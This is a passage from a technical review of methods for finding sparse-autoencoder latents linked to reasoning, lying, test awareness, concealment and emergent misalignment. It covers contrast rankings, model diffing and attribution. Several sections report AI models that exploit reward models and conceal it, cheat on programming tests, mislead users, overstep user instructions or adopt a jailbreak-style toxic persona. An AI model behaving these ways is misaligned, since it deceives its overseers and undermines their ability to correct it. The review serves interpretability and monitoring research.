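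A large dictionary also produces false positives with the simpler scores. Among a million latents with no real difference, about 1,000 would pass a significance test at the 1-in-1,000 level. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen estimated the effect of chance by shuffling their texts between the sets 200 times and recording the largest difference in any latent each time. A real difference should exceed nearly all of these maximums. Even then, a contrast score cannot show that a latent causes the behaviour.

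### "Reasoning" latents that respond to stock phrases

The most thorough test of contrast rankings concerns reasoning rather than safety. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared written reasoning with ordinary web text from the Pile. The reasoning came from a collection of difficult maths problems with worked solutions and a collection of general questions with step-by-step answers. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them into pieces of 64 tokens, took each latent's maximum activation and kept the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's d. They did this in 22 configurations covering six models, several layers and, in two cases, a different ranking score.

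In the 14 main configurations, the top 100 latents had an average Cohen's d between 0.68 and 1.04, a medium to large effect by the usual conventions. Ma and colleagues then tested whether words alone could explain this effect. For each latent, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into the web text, at the start, at random points or in place of other words. They measured the rise in activation, again with Cohen's d, and used the largest value from any insertion method.

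Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in the main configurations rose by at least 0.2. This threshold is low, and a latent that meets it may still not be as active as it is on real reasoning. Between 23% and 66% showed a large effect, of 0.8 or more. The results also depend on the model, and on Gemma 2 2B only one or two candidates in 100 showed a large effect. Ranking by AUC or by how often each latent was active, instead of by Cohen's d, didn't help. In the one configuration where the researchers tried this, 95% and 96% of the candidates responded to inserted tokens, compared with 90% under Cohen's d.

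In each configuration, the researchers took up to 20 candidates that did not respond to inserted tokens and used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. Gemini received the latent's top tokens and examples, guessed what pattern the latent detected, and wrote two kinds of text. The first kind had the pattern but contained no reasoning, and counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent to more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning. The second kind paraphrased the original reasoning, and counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, and stopped early if it found three counterexamples of each kind.

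Ma and colleagues tested 248 latents this way in their main configurations and 126 in the others, and none passed as a genuine reasoning latent. Many activated on phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down", or on the formal style of "We are given". In a small test, steering one model with three latents did not improve its reasoning. They describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but one latent cut accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Steering at that strength probably damaged the model's output in general, so the drop is poor evidence about what the latent represents.

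The test is deliberately strict. To count as genuine, a latent had to be active on reasoning, inactive on other text with the same phrases, and stable when the reasoning was reworded. A determined search for three failures of each kind could reject a latent that is right 95% of the time, even though such a latent might be very useful in a monitor. The study also covers only single latents, and Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be spread over many latents or mixed with verbal cues in one. Their dictionaries had between 16,384 and 65,536 latents, so a much larger dictionary might contain a latent more specific to reasoning.

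The starting contrast was also very poorly matched, since maths solutions differ from web pages in topic, format and vocabulary. Better-matched negatives would probably have removed many of the phrase detectors before any further test. The study does establish that a large d from an unmatched contrast is very weak evidence about what a latent represents.

### Why sparsity may favour simple cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this problem. They describe the model's activation on a reasoning text as a fixed cue plus a part that varies from text to text:

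$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The cue, for example the word "wait", always has direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ and strength $a$. The varying part $\mathbf{g}$ points in a random direction in a space of $k-1$ other dimensions, has an expected squared length of 1, and is scaled by $b$. The dictionary is assumed to be ideal, with one latent for each of the $k$ directions, so the SAE could rebuild $\mathbf{h}$ perfectly if there were no sparsity penalty.

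With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best code reduces every activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue latent therefore keeps an activation of $a - \lambda/2$. The varying part is spread thinly over many latents, most of which fall below the cutoff. If $\mathbf{z}_{2:k}$ is the list of activations that remain for that part, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{z}_{2:k} \rVert_2^2\right] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

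With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue and the varying part are equally strong, and the cue latent has an activation of 0.8. The code keeps at most 5.4% of the varying part's squared length if that part has 100 dimensions, and less than 0.01% if it has 400. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K largest activations.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the varying part has no preferred direction. If lies shared even a moderately consistent direction, that direction would count as a cue in this model, and the dictionary could keep it. An SAE can also learn a separate latent for a combination that recurs, like the diagonal direction in the earlier example. The theorem takes the dictionary as given and does not describe training. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, which seems appropriate.

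### What carries over to deception and test awareness

Stock phrases, which fill written reasoning, are less of a problem when searching for deception latents, because a lie can use exactly the same words as a true statement. But a contrast can still pick up the vocabulary of the situations that produce lies, as the insider-trading ranking seems to have done with trading terms. A search that rejects every latent individually may also miss a useful group. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, detectors that used many latents together worked about as well as those on raw activations, and some worked better when the model was under pressure to cause harm.

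*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) provides direct evidence of a similar confusion for test awareness. Devbunova trained linear classifiers on the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B to tell test questions from ordinary user requests. The test questions came from standard benchmarks and the requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. The requests originally had a median length of 113 characters, against 248 for the questions, so Devbunova sampled requests to match the questions' lengths.

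The classifier identified 98.8% of the benchmark questions and made no errors on the ordinary requests. But when a language model rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured problems, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. The classifier had evidently learned the format of benchmark questions, and ranking latents on the same texts would probably put those for multiple-choice layouts near the top.

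Devbunova then trained a classifier on both formats in both classes, and the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This large improvement doesn't show that the new classifier detects testing. All the ordinary requests, in both formats, came from ShareGPT, and none of the test prompts did, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the kinds of things ShareGPT users ask about. The informal "test" prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset and may contain no sign of a test.

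### Concealment and confession

One independent study applied this kind of comparison to a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Anthropic released as a testbed. Researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to avoid admitting this when questioned. A public dataset for the model has 3,573 prompts, each with one response that conceals the behaviour and one that confesses to it.

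*Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* follows up an earlier comparison of these responses, in which the model read each response without the prompt. Hoffend averaged the activations over each response, passed the average through an SAE with 65,536 latents, and compared the two groups. After a strict correction for the number of latents, 43 were more active on concealment.

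Some of these latents would have been hard to find with a label search. One was active on praise such as "That's an excellent question", which the responses used before changing the subject, and a person looking for deception would be unlikely to search for compliments. Another was active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to". But both may be phrase detectors of the kind that Ma and colleagues describe. An easy check for the first would be to add the same compliment to a confession and see whether the latent is still active.

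The effect disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation instead of the response alone. Hoffend interprets this to mean that the signal is confined to the response, but the choice of statistical test could also explain it. Hoffend later acknowledged using tests for independent samples, in which differences between prompts add noise and can hide a small effect. A paired test would largely cancel out the prompt's contribution, because both responses in a pair follow the same prompt. Averaging before encoding is another weakness, because the SAE was trained on single tokens, and a latent that is active on only a few of them can vanish in the average.

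Hoffend also repeated the comparison on the original Llama model, without the deceptive training. The figures are differences in activation, concealment minus confession:

| Latent | Typical text | Deceptive model | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | not described | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 | AI describing itself | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | praise, then a change of subject | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
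| 57634 | not described | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

(The last latent did not pass the strict correction.) The original model had nothing to conceal, so the differences in the right-hand column must come from the wording of the responses. This wording accounts for half of the praise latent's effect. The deceptive training seems to have added or strengthened the rest, but that doesn't make the latents signs of active concealment, because the deceptive model was reading finished responses without a question and so was not hiding anything.

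The praise latent's difference was close to zero after two intermediate stages of training and reached 0.0398 only after the last, in which the model learned to resist interrogation. Hoffend concludes that this last stage produced the deflection latents, which is hard to reconcile with the praise latent's difference of 0.0200 in the original model. The follow-up also conflicts with the earlier figures for latent 57634. It describes the latent's direction as reversed between the original and the trained model, but the earlier figures are positive for both.

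### Building better negatives

A good negative resembles a positive in everything except the behaviour. For lying, one can come close by keeping the answers fixed and changing the facts. Suppose the model has notes on a museum's opening hours, and a visitor asks whether it is open on Monday. There are four combinations, and two invented latents show why all four are necessary:

| Notes | Answer | | Latent for "closed" in the answer | Latent for false answers |
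|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | "open" | true | 0 | 0 |
| open | "closed" | false | 1 | 1 |
| closed | "open" | false | 0 | 1 |
| closed | "closed" | true | 1 | 0 |

The same answers appear in both the true and false sets, so the sets match in words, length, format and topic. The latent for the word "closed" averages 0.5 on both sets, so it drops out of the ranking. The latent for false answers averages 1 on false answers and 0 on true ones. With only the first two rows, the two latents would have tied.

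This design still cannot separate lies from other false statements. A latent for contradictions between a text and its context would score as high as one for lying. The negatives should therefore include honest mistakes and falsehoods not meant to be believed, such as a line in a play.

Another problem is that the researcher wrote the answers, so the model reads lies rather than telling them. Lies the model writes itself are more relevant but harder to match. A reasonable compromise is to rank latents on the matched set and then check the top ones on the model's own lies.

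For test awareness, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in the wording that suggests a test or real use. The prompts in each pair share a task and match in style, length and topic. This avoids the format problem that Devbunova found, but some of the test prompts mention benchmarks or tests explicitly, so a latent for the word "benchmark" could still separate many of the pairs. It would help to add ordinary requests that contain the word, such as a request for help designing a benchmark, and tests that are recognisable only from an artificial scenario.

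Texts that discuss the behaviour are useful negatives too, but dropping every latent that is active on them would be unwise. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) compared a Gemma model's latents when it produced insecure code with and without a warning attached. The same latents were highly active in both cases, and the paper concludes that the model does not separate describing an act from performing it. A simpler explanation is that the insecure code, which was present both times, activated them. Either way, excluding every latent active on the code with warnings would have removed latents that were also active on the code without them.

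Matching also brings in the researcher's assumptions, because the ranking misses whatever the positives and negatives share. Suppose a model's lies tend to be more reassuring than its honest answers, and the researcher makes the honest answers equally reassuring. A latent for reassurance then won't rank highly, even if it plays a part in the lying. Running a loosely matched contrast as well, and looking closely at the latents that only it finds, can help catch such omissions.

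### Trying to break a candidate

The tests that Ma and colleagues used on reasoning can be adapted to check whether a high-ranking latent tracks lying. The first test inserts the tokens that activate the latent most into honest answers. It also inserts the same number of random words into other copies of those answers as a control, because any odd insertion may disturb the activations. If the chosen tokens raise the latent to the level it reaches on lies and the random words don't, the latent probably detects those tokens rather than lying.

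The opposite test is to paraphrase the lies without those words, for example by changing "I have never seen that file" to "That document is new to me". Someone who doesn't know the latent's activations should check that each paraphrase is still a lie, because rewording can turn a false statement into a vague or true one. Changes of format are also worth trying, such as turning a paragraph into a list or translating it.

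For a monitor, failure rates are more useful than a verdict based on three counterexamples. A latent that stays active on 45 of 50 paraphrased lies and activates on only 2 of 50 honest answers with inserted words is imperfect but deserves further work. One that stays active on only 10 of the 50 paraphrases was mostly tracking the original wording. It is best to set the activation threshold in advance and to test on lies not used to rank the latents, since the top latents of a large dictionary will always look better on the texts used to select them.

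## Comparing a model before and after training

Contrasting sets of prompts keeps the model fixed and varies the text. Model diffing does the reverse: the researcher runs two versions of a model on the same prompts, usually from before and after some training, and ranks latents by how much their activations differ. For a set of prompts $E$, the score of latent $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E}\left(\bar{a}_i^{\text{after}}(x) - \bar{a}_i^{\text{before}}(x)\right)$$

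where $\bar{a}_i(x)$ is the latent's average activation over the tokens of text $x$. The same SAE encodes both versions, so each latent has the same decoder direction in both. If both versions read identical text, then differences in wording, length or format can't affect the ranking. They can if each version writes its own answers.

The method requires two closely related models, only one of which shows the behaviour. Developers have such a pair whenever a round of training produces unwanted behaviour, and researchers can also create one on purpose. For example, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares a clean model with a copy that has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the prompt. Model diffing is little use for a behaviour that both versions share, because the latents behind it may not change.

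### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The best-known use of model diffing concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave maliciously on unrelated prompts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched OpenAI's GPT-4o dictionary for the latents responsible. They fine-tuned nine copies of GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples each. Eight copies each learned to give obviously wrong advice on one subject, such as health or law, and the ninth learned to write insecure code. The copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

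The search then went as follows:

1. The researchers ran the original model and the nine copies on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.
2. They averaged each latent's rise over the nine copies and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest average, about one in 2,100.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of the layer's activations. A grading model scored the answers for malicious, illegal or unethical content, and the researchers kept the 40 latents that produced the most.
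4. They tried each of the 40 at 15 strengths and used the highest one that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The final set was the ten latents with the strongest effects.

The table gives each latent's rank by average rise on the 44 prompts. The last column gives the rank when the researchers used examples from the fine-tuning data instead. The first four latents had the strongest effects on misalignment.

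| Latent | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

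In web text, the toxic persona latent is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. It responds especially to jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules, and its peak activation distinguished these jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.96. Strengthening the latent made GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and weakening it made the misaligned copies less misaligned.

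Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens these representations, because a villain or a mocker is more likely to give bad advice, and the character's other traits emerge as well. As evidence, they found that steering the original model with the toxic persona latent alone made it better at predicting the incorrect answers in every bad-advice dataset.

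Six of the ten latents have something to do with sarcasm, which a label search for malice would probably have missed.

### What each cut could have discarded

The search began with one dictionary, which OpenAI had trained on middle-layer activations from GPT-4o before any chat training. Using this dictionary assumes that the relevant concepts already existed and were visible in that layer. A fixed dictionary has no latent for a concept that fine-tuning creates. Researchers can instead train a crosscoder, a single dictionary for the models before and after fine-tuning, in which each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. A latent whose decoder vector is long for one model and almost zero for the other may represent a concept that only one of them has.

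According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the crosscoder latents that appear exclusive to one model are active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many respond to several unrelated things. In a toy model with known shared and exclusive factors, a small dictionary reproduced this gap in frequency, but a larger one trained on fewer factors did not. Some apparent differences between models may therefore come from training the dictionary. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are also not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes, and proposes a version designed to detect them.

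To choose the 44 prompts, a researcher must already know the behaviour and how to bring it out. Wang and colleagues call this an unfair advantage, and checked how much it mattered by ranking the latents on 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead. The four most important latents were still in the top 100, as the table shows. This is encouraging for anyone who has a suspicious dataset but doesn't know what it will do to the model. However, the check covered only the ranking. The steering steps still needed prompts and a grader for misalignment, so they would have filtered out a latent that caused some other problem.

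Averaging over nine copies assumes that the cause is shared by all of them. Suppose a latent for engines rises by 0.9 in the car-advice copy and not at all in the others, while a latent for mockery rises by 0.2 in every copy. The averages are 0.1 and 0.2, so mockery ranks higher. Averaging is useful for finding a general cause, but it would hide a latent that explained the misalignment of only one copy.

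The cutoff at 1,000 seems fairly generous, since none of the final ten ranked below 573. A cutoff at 200 would have kept only four of them. Nobody steered with the latents ranked below 1,000, so we don't know how many of those would have worked.

Keeping only the largest rises also excluded every latent that fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) later reported steering with the 1,000 latents that fell most. Several of them, including latents for advice and for answers to questions, restored good behaviour in the misaligned copies when strengthened. The most effective was the latent that had fallen furthest, which is most active on explanatory web pages and on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. Strengthening it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned copies. But many of the latents that best restored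 good behaviour had little effect on the original model when weakened, so a search for latents that *cause* misalignment could have missed them even if it had included latents that fell.

The fixed strength of 0.4 was a compromise, and a latent that works well only at a much lower or higher strength may not have reached the final 40. The limit on incoherence removes latents that merely damage the text. The researchers replaced absurd or satirical answers with new samples before scoring, so a latent that made the model ridiculous rather than malicious would have scored low. They steered with one latent at a time, which would miss latents that work only in combination.

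### Using the toxic persona latent as a warning

Across the fine-tuning subjects Wang and colleagues examined, the rise in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. For the top latents, even the average activation on a single prompt was usually enough to tell them apart, although prompts that bring out misalignment worked better than unrelated ones. These results are partly circular, because the researchers chose the toxic persona latent for its rise in nine of the misaligned models.

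When a model was trained on a mix of good and bad data, the latent's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent's activation also rose in a copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the same prompts but behaved deceptively in other evaluations.

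A low reading on the toxic persona latent is less informative than a high one. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on some human-written datasets, it gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned, but the latent was not very active. These answers were often garbled and less malicious, and the researchers think they have a different cause. A monitor that relied on this latent alone would have missed them.

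In a preliminary search, OpenAI researchers also used the cheating model to find a deception latent. They took the 100 latents that were most active after the cheating fine-tuning, on prompts that test for deception, sabotage of oversight and invented facts. One was highly active on conversations in which one character lies to another. It was the second-best latent for making GPT-4o confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have. In the hidden-identity game, by contrast, steering with latents labelled for deception mostly failed. The OpenAI researchers selected their latent by both its activation and its effect, so it isn't surprising that it worked better, but the result shows that a latent about lying can affect whether a model misleads people.

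### The same search in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, partially replicated the result in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and used dictionaries of 131,072 latents, about a sixteenth the size of OpenAI's. They recorded activations only at the last token before the answer, where the activations contain much of the information the model will use to respond. They calculated the average change in the raw activations, rather than averaging latent activations, and ranked latents by the cosine similarity between this change and each latent's decoder direction.

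They kept the top 200 latents for each layer. To choose a layer, they steered with these latents while the model answered 32 multiple-choice questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. They then picked ten latents per model by hand, using labels and relevance scores from Claude. The ten for Llama include latents for an evil persona, psychological manipulation, scams and nonsense, and two of the ten for Qwen concern sarcasm. Setting all ten to zero at once significantly reduced misaligned answers in both models while keeping the text coherent. Some misaligned answers remained, so these latents are only part of the explanation.

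The ranking was fairly stable across training runs. Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model three times with different random seeds, and the three top-200 lists shared 145 latents for Llama and 158 for Qwen. All ten of the chosen Llama latents were on all three lists, but only five of the ten chosen Qwen latents were.

They also compared dictionaries trained on different data. Those trained with chat data produced substantially more relevant latents than one trained only on ordinary text, though the researchers were not very confident in this result. OpenAI's dictionary had succeeded without chat data, but it was much larger and was trained on more than 200 times as many tokens.

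Many of the misalignment latents also rose in a model fine-tuned on *good* medical advice, so a rise from the original model is not a reliable sign of bad training data. The rise was smaller than in the bad-advice model but still surprised the researchers, who tentatively suggest that chat training strongly suppresses these latents and that any further fine-tuning partly undoes this.

### A control for the subject of the training data

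One remedy is to compare two fine-tuned models instead of comparing one with the original. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained a misaligned and an aligned version of each model on the same subject and subtracted the aligned version's activations. With invented numbers, the control works like this:

| Latent | Original | Good medical advice | Bad medical advice | Rise from original | Bad minus good |
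|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Jailbreak persona | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the trained model were compared with the original, the medical latent would rank first. Comparing it with the control instead removes the medical latent from the ranking and leaves only the part of the persona latent's rise that is specific to bad advice.

The study covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, with medical, legal and computer-security data. The misaligned versions gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of the test questions, while no aligned version did so more than once in 240 answers. For each subject, Vetter and colleagues took the 200 latents with the largest positive difference as possible causes of misalignment and the 200 with the largest negative difference as possible protections against it.

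Even with the control, most of these candidates had nothing obvious to do with alignment. Many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a conversation. The researchers therefore read the labels and selected about 30 latents per model, favouring topics that earlier studies had found, such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm. (This makes it less surprising that they found the same topics again.) They steered the aligned models with the selected latents, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers:

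| Model | Selected | Caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

Fine-tuning had given Llama misalignment rates of 23% on medical, 24% on legal and 27% on security data, so its best latent had roughly the same effect as training. The best Gemma 3 latent had a much larger effect than training. That latent is active on attempts to turn the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" character, much like GPT-4o's toxic persona latent. Arditi and Chen had already reported three of the four Llama latents that worked, although the two groups ranked latents differently.

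Strengthening latents that had become less active after training also reduced misalignment. Strengthening one for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered the misalignment rate of the medical Gemma 2 model from 27.5% to 1.25%. Weakening the latents that were most effective at causing misalignment did not always remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, weakening the top latents failed to restore good behaviour across all three subjects.

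Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random latents per model from the top 200, to check whether any latent from that pool would have the same effect. The random latents produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% in Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected latents. A latent with a large shift was therefore still unlikely to be a cause, and reading the labels improved the odds considerably. The experiment lacks a comparison with latents that have equally suggestive labels but lie outside the top 200. If those worked just as well, the diffing would have added little to a label search.

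The researchers then looked for web documents that strongly activate the successful latents, and found many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for each latent increased the activation of 21 of the 23 latents they tested. But when they trained models on human-written documents chosen for three of these latents, the models became incoherent more often than misaligned. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did cause some coherent misalignment, up to 10% in Gemma 3. Evidently, training that increases a latent's activation doesn't always produce the same behaviour as steering with that latent.

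### The latents that change most need not be the cause

Training changes many things at once, and a latent's activation can rise because of the behaviour, alongside it, or for an unrelated reason. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) acknowledge that the latents with the largest activation differences in OpenAI's own search need not cause the behaviour, so steering with only those latents may miss the most important ones.

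The ranks in the two persona studies illustrate the problem. None of the nine GPT-4o latents that rose more than the toxic persona latent made the final ten. In Gemma 3, a latent for sarcastic asides ranked between 24 and 32 on the three subjects and produced a misalignment rate of 11%, while the jailbreak latent ranked between 87 and 120 and produced 62%. Another latent, for justifying lethal force, produced 12.5%. It fell for the security data, ranked 4,063rd for the medical data, and ranked last of the 200 candidates for the legal data, so a slightly stricter cutoff would have excluded it from testing.

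Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between a latent's rank and its steering effect in any of the four models. But they looked only at latents that had passed the cutoff, and a correlation is harder to see within such a narrow range. The result means rank is a poor guide to which candidates to test first, but the top 200 may still contain a higher proportion of causal latents than the rest of the dictionary.

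Longer training makes it harder to identify the latents behind a behavior by how much they changed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes an attempt to explain how post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, had affected misconduct in coding tasks. The researchers took transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and let both the pretrained and the final model continue. Cheating on tasks and overstepping the user's instructions had increased most, while deception and destructive actions had decreased modestly. But the researchers struggled to find a clear correlation between how much SAE latents shifted over post-training and the effects of steering them. They give no figures for this, so it is hard to say how weak the relationship was.

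They also found that the effects of individual latents often changed during training. This is a separate problem, and a simplified calculation shows why diffing can't detect it. Suppose a latent's contribution to a behaviour is its activation $a$ times its effect per unit of activation, $e$. If training changes these to $a'$ and $e'$, the contribution changes by

$$a'e' - ae = (a' - a)\,e + a'(e' - e)$$

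Model diffing measures only the change in a latent's activation, $a' - a$. If a latent's activation is 2 both before and after training, but its effect per unit of activation rises from 0.1 to 0.4, its contribution quadruples while the measured difference is zero.

Anthropic's comparison spans all of post-training, whereas each OpenAI copy was fine-tuned on only a few thousand examples on one subject. Wang and colleagues had said their case was relatively easy because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the misalignment was prominent. Model diffing is therefore most promising for comparing checkpoints close together in training, ideally with a control model trained on harmless data of the same kind. For some of the Mythos behaviours, Anthropic also used a much simpler method. It searched the training data for key phrases and commands from the misconduct and found examples that had probably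 reinforced it.

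## Tracing a chosen output back to latents

Unlike model diffing, attribution accounts for how strongly each unit of a latent's activation affects an output that the researcher chooses, and it needs only one model.

### From ablation to attribution

The direct way to measure a latent's contribution is to remove it and run the model again. Let $M$ be a number that describes the chosen output, usually the model's score for one token (its logit) minus its score for an alternative. At a given token of the prompt, latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and adds $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ to the residual-stream vector $\mathbf{x}$. Its exact effect is

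$$E_i = M(\mathbf{x}) - M(\mathbf{x} - f_i\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Ablating latents one at a time takes a separate run for each active latent on each token, so a 100-token prompt with 200 active latents per token takes 20,000 runs.

Attribution avoids these runs with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats $M$ as a straight line in the neighbourhood of $\mathbf{x}$. Then $M(\mathbf{x} - f_i\mathbf{d}_i) \approx M(\mathbf{x}) - f_i\,(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} M \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$, and the effect becomes

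$$E_i \approx A_i = f_i\,(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} M \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

The part in brackets is the slope of the output along the latent's decoder direction. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, gives the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} M$ at every token. After that, each latent costs only a dot product and a multiplication. An invented example shows how the ranking can differ from a ranking by activation:

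| Latent | Activation | Slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Latent A is ten times as active as latent B but contributes half as much. Latent C has by far the steepest slope, so it might be the best of the three for steering, but it was inactive and contributed nothing to this output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make the same distinction between the gradient alone, which finds latents that could cause an output, and attribution, which finds latents that did.

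The formula compares the latent's activation with zero, but a researcher can subtract a different baseline from $f_i$, such as the latent's average activation. If latent A's average is 4, its attribution falls from 0.10 to 0.02, which makes sense for a latent that is active almost everywhere. In attribution patching, the older method this one is based on, the baseline is the activation on a second prompt. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that this version takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the researcher scores.

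### Kobe Bryant and the capital of California

Templeton and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2024. They had Claude 3 Sonnet complete the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The output they traced was the logit of "Sacramento", the right answer, minus the logit of "Albany", the model's most likely alternative. They wanted to find latents for the several steps between Bryant and Sacramento.

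The five latents with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capital cities, Los Angeles (mainly its telephone area codes) and the Lakers, Bryant's team. Someone reading through the latents in order of activation would probably have stopped before reaching some of these, since the Lakers latent ranked 70th, the California latent 97th and the area-code latent 162nd. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also in the top ten by ablation effect, compared with three of the ten most active latents.

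The researchers then asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead. The latents for Bryant and the Lakers still had the largest effects, but those for California and Los Angeles now had little effect. This is a useful check because latents that were merely on topic should have ranked about the same for both questions.

Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With some other baseline tokens, the top latents concerned trivia questions or places in general. The researchers suspect that these latents led the model to name a city in the first place. For some other prompts, attribution and ablation mostly found latents for the input text or the output word. The intermediate steps may have happened in layers that the dictionary didn't cover.

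In these case studies, the researchers also ablated every active latent, and the results had a correlation of 0.8 with attribution. Attribution is therefore good enough for shortlisting latents, which they could then check by ablation. They also used attribution to find latents that contributed to Claude's refusals of harmful requests.

### Comparing a bad answer with a good one

Misaligned answers are usually longer than one token, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing adapted attribution to whole completions. They looked for latents that were active while the model processed the prompt and that made a bad completion $C$ more likely. They used the log-loss $L$ on $C$ as the output to trace back, which is lower when the model gives $C$ a higher probability. If removing a latent would raise $L$, the latent was making $C$ more likely.

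They replaced each direction's value with its average instead of zero. At prompt token $t$, the estimated rise in loss is

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) = -(\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the model's activation vector, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is its average over many prompts, and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the loss. They averaged this over the prompt's tokens. They then did the same for a good completion $C'$ that the model had written to the same prompt, and subtracted.

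The two completions share a prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical. The difference at each token is therefore

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = -\big((\mathbf{g}_t^{C} - \mathbf{g}_t^{C'}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

An activation contrast on these tokens would be zero for every latent. Attribution can still distinguish the latents, because the same activation can make one completion more likely relative to the other.

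This version uses the projection of the whole activation vector onto the latent's decoder direction and ignores the SAE's encoder, so a latent that the encoder sets to zero can still get a score if the activation vector points partly in its direction.

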